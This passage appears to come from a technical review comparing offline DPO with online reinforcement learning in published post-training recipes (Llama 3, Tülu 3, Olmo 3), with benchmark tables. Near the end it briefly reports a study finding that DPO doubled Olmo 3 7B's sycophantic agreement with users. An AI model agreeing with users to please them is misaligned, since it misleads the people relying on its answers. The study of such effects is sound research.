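Ordinary training also seems to lose more variety than it has to. *Escaping Policy Contraction* modifies PPO to balance reward, entropy and KL divergence at every update and to steer entropy toward a target. On preference data with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, this raised win rates by 2 to 4 points over PPO and kept a larger share of the starting model's responses reasonably likely (an increase of 0.2 to 0.3).

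More variety isn't always better, though. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity in reasoning to the reverse KL and approximates a forward KL instead. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, the reverse KL worked better for mathematics, and the paper suggests that the forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

Online sampling may reduce diversity further than the objective requires. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a study of image generators, points out that the KL penalty acts only on samples that the policy generates. If a style that once made up 10% of a policy's outputs has fallen to 0.1%, a batch of 64 samples has only about a 6% chance of containing it. Most batches then contain no example of that style whose probability the penalty could raise.

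## What do published training recipes use?

Most experiments comparing online and offline training change one thing at a time on a small model, but a developer preparing a model for release has to choose a whole sequence of training stages. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 with repeated rounds of DPO and no policy-gradient method. Several open recipes since then have used offline and online training in sequence, with DPO on responses collected in advance followed by online reinforcement learning with a verifier.

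### Llama 3: six rounds of DPO

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. Each of six rounds had these steps:

1. Sample two responses to each prompt from two different recent models.
2. Ask annotators which response is better and by how much, and encourage them to edit the better one.
3. Train a reward model on all the human comparisons collected so far.
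4. Sample 10 to 30 responses per prompt from a recent model, keep the one with the highest reward, and use it in supervised fine-tuning.
5. Train with DPO, mainly on the newest human comparisons.

Meta's recipe is semi-online training with a very long interval between refreshes. Meta used the newest comparisons for DPO because the responses in them were closer to what the current policy would write. Each round also added new human judgments, so any benefit from repeating the process could come from those judgments as well as from the newer responses.

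Meta's researchers also tried PPO. They found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions, but they give no figures with this claim.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" describes two changes that were needed to keep DPO stable. The first was to exclude formatting tokens from the loss. These tokens appear in both responses of a pair, so the loss pushes their probability both up and down, and Meta's researchers suspected that this caused the model to repeat itself or stop abruptly. The second was to add a supervised term with a weight of 0.2 to stop the chosen responses from losing probability.

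In early programming experiments, supervised training of the 405B model on its own output didn't help and could even make the model worse. The researchers then tested the generated programs and kept only the conversations that passed every check.

### Tülu 3: which responses to compare

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that starts from the Llama 3.1 base models. The recipe applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which here means PPO with a verifier in place of the reward model.

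To build the preference pairs, the researchers sampled four responses to each prompt from a pool of models. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

The researchers compared three datasets to test whether including the model's own responses in training helps. The first contained only other models' responses, the second always paired a response from the supervised starting model with one from another model, and the third mixed the two kinds of pairs. Including the model's own responses improved the average benchmark score after DPO. The training was still offline, however, because the starting model generated all of its responses before DPO began. In the final data for the 8-billion-parameter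 model, the set labeled on-policy made up about 7% of the 271,409 pairs.

### Tülu 3: DPO or PPO

Lambert and colleagues compared several preference methods on an early checkpoint, all with UltraFeedback data.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

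Length-normalized DPO divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. With $\beta=5$, it behaves like ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.02$ when both responses are 250 tokens long. It was the only method to beat the starting model, but it also had the most settings to choose from. Training for one epoch instead of three, with all other settings the same, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. This 3.9-point gain is larger than any difference between the best runs of DPO, PPO and length-normalized DPO.

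In a later comparison, the researchers ran PPO and DPO on the same prompts and trained PPO's reward model on the same preference data that DPO used. PPO scored slightly lower than DPO. It took about 28 hours on two nodes, while DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many node-hours. The researchers had not tuned the reward model and thought that more tuning or compute might improve PPO. They chose DPO for preference training because it used less compute, and kept PPO mainly for tasks with a verifier.

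Ivison and colleagues had found PPO slightly ahead, but a weaker reward model or different settings could easily reverse such a small difference.

### Adding a verifier at the end

Tülu 3's RLVR stage used about 30,000 prompts, covering grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions that a program can check. For the 8B model, GSM8K accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, MATH from 42.0% to 43.7% and IFEval from 81.1% to 82.4%. The 8B model's average over all benchmarks rose by only 0.4 points, and the 70B model's rose by 0.1. Adding a reward model's score to the verifier's reward made the results noisier and lowered GSM8K accuracy.

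Lambert and colleagues also ran RLVR on GSM8K without the DPO stage, starting from the weaker supervised model. Training reached the same reward on the training problems as it did from the DPO model, but moved the model further from its starting point. Runs that started from the DPO model usually did better on test problems.

Ai2 kept these three stages for its next models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 switched from PPO to GRPO for RLVR when training the 32-billion-parameter version. This removed the need for a reward model, which Tülu 3 had used to initialize PPO's value model.

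### Olmo 3: pairs from two other models

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applies the same sequence to newer models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. According to the paper, most of the recent projects that trained open reasoning models had skipped preference training, which developers saw mainly as a way to match human preferences.

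The Think models' preference data follows the delta learning approach. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. To test whether the contrast mattered, the researchers started from a 7B development model with an average score of 70.3. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone lowered the score to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

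The chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B, a much stronger model that averaged 83.2. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the model had already learned from better examples.

These pairs helped even though Olmo 3 did not generate any of them. Earlier studies found that offline data works best when it resembles the model's own responses, and that may be true here too. Much of Olmo 3's supervised data came from QwQ-32B, another model from the developer of Qwen3, so Olmo 3's responses may already have resembled Qwen3's.

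### Does DPO still help if reinforcement learning follows?

Ettinger and colleagues also ran RLVR for 1,000 steps on the 7B Think model with and without the DPO stage. The average in the table covers ten benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| Supervised, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
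| Supervised, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| Supervised, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with RLVR, so most of its benefit remained when RLVR was used. But about a third of the 2.2 points came from GPQA, and the scores come from single runs.

RLVR might also catch up if it ran for longer. The researchers later extended the 32B Think model's run from 750 steps to 2,300, and its performance had still not leveled off. The DPO stage also gave the model extra prompts and responses from Qwen3 32B, and no run gave online DPO the same resources. The experiment supports adding an offline stage before reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that offline pairs are better than online ones.

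The researchers think DPO helps because it lets the model solve more problems at least occasionally. The DPO model's responses had lower entropy than the supervised model's, but it solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts at each. If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it can already solve sometimes, a model that can occasionally solve more problems is a better starting point.

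### What each stage improved

The reports also give scores after each stage. Each cell lists the scores after supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected win rates.

| Model | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 405B | 63.4, 59.9, 67.3 | 82.4, 85.0, 86.0 | 30.4, 49.8, 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 94.4, 92.4, 95.1 | 77.9, 75.9, 88.2 | 43.9, 50.6, 52.1 |
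| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 65.1, 79.6, 87.3 | 81.7, 82.0, 85.6 | 21.8, 43.3, 40.9 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 74.4, 86.6, 93.4 | 87.7, 87.3, 88.8 | 42.2, 69.7, 59.8 |

DPO produced most of the improvement in chat. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics and instruction following in all four models, but it lowered the 32B Instruct model's chat score by 9.9 points. DPO's effect on mathematics ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 14.5.

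These scores don't show what each stage would do on its own, because every stage starts from the model produced by the previous stage. The stages also use different prompts and rewards, so reinforcement learning's gains on mathematics may come from the verifier as much as from online sampling.

The offline stage can also teach unwanted behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. The DPO data included 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen3 models and another 125,000 labeled by a GPT judge. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the Qwen3 pairs alone. When one model always writes the chosen response and another the rejected one, DPO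 may teach any consistent difference between their responses, including unwanted ones.

### How online is the online stage?

Neither Tülu 3 nor Olmo 3 used strictly on-policy samples for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 trained on the second most recent batch of responses while generating new ones, to keep its GPUs busy.

Olmo 3's reasoning responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so generation took most of the time. In a representative run, the training GPUs were busy for only 125 of the about 1,000 seconds in each step. The 32B run used 20 nodes for generation and 8 for training.

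Olmo 3's system updates the generator's parameters without waiting for unfinished responses, so the beginning and end of one response can come from different versions of the policy. In a speed test, this change raised generation from 1,358 to 2,949 tokens per second, and Ettinger and colleagues report no loss of accuracy. That result fits the evidence that slightly old samples can work well on tasks with a verifier.

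Tülu 3 limited drift with a KL penalty, and its average scores usually fell when a weaker penalty let the policy move further. Olmo 3 removed the penalty and had no such problem, possibly in part because its training prompts covered a wider range. When the researchers trained only on precise instructions, chat scores fell as instruction following improved, but training on a mixture of tasks avoided the drop.

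### The recipes side by side

| Model | Stages | Who wrote the preference responses | Who chose the winners | Online method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Supervised and DPO, six rounds | Recent Llama 3 models | Human annotators | None, but new responses each round |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Supervised, DPO, RLVR | Mostly other models, some by the starting model | GPT-4o | PPO |
| OLMo 2 32B (2025) | Supervised, DPO, RLVR | A pool of models | An AI judge | GRPO |
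| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Supervised, DPO, RLVR | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | No judge; the larger model always won | Modified GRPO |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | Supervised, DPO, RLVR | The same two models, plus a wider pool | A GPT judge for part of the data | Modified GRPO |

In his lecture, Lambert lists three other developers that used DPO in 2025. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 with DPO on reasoning responses after supervised training. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalized DPO on semi-online data before a final RLVR stage. For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with a related loss in one offline stage, using data scored by a reward model that writes out its judgments.

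### Why a recipe may not use the best method

Developers choose methods partly for practical reasons. Meta and Ai2 both cited compute as a reason to prefer DPO to PPO. For the Think models, Ai2 stopped using its earlier method of building preference pairs, partly because there were too few open reasoning models to form a varied pool. Ettinger and colleagues reused the 7B model's data mixture for the 32B model because reinforcement learning experiments were too expensive to test every combination of data and settings.

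Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both come from Ai2 and share researchers and code, so their detailed ablations don't independently confirm each other. The ablations also don't establish what works best for the Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM or Mistral families, whose developers have different resources and goals.

Closed developers disclose even less. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, hypothesizes that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources to use methods with higher peak performance. Outsiders can't test this without published comparisons from those labs.
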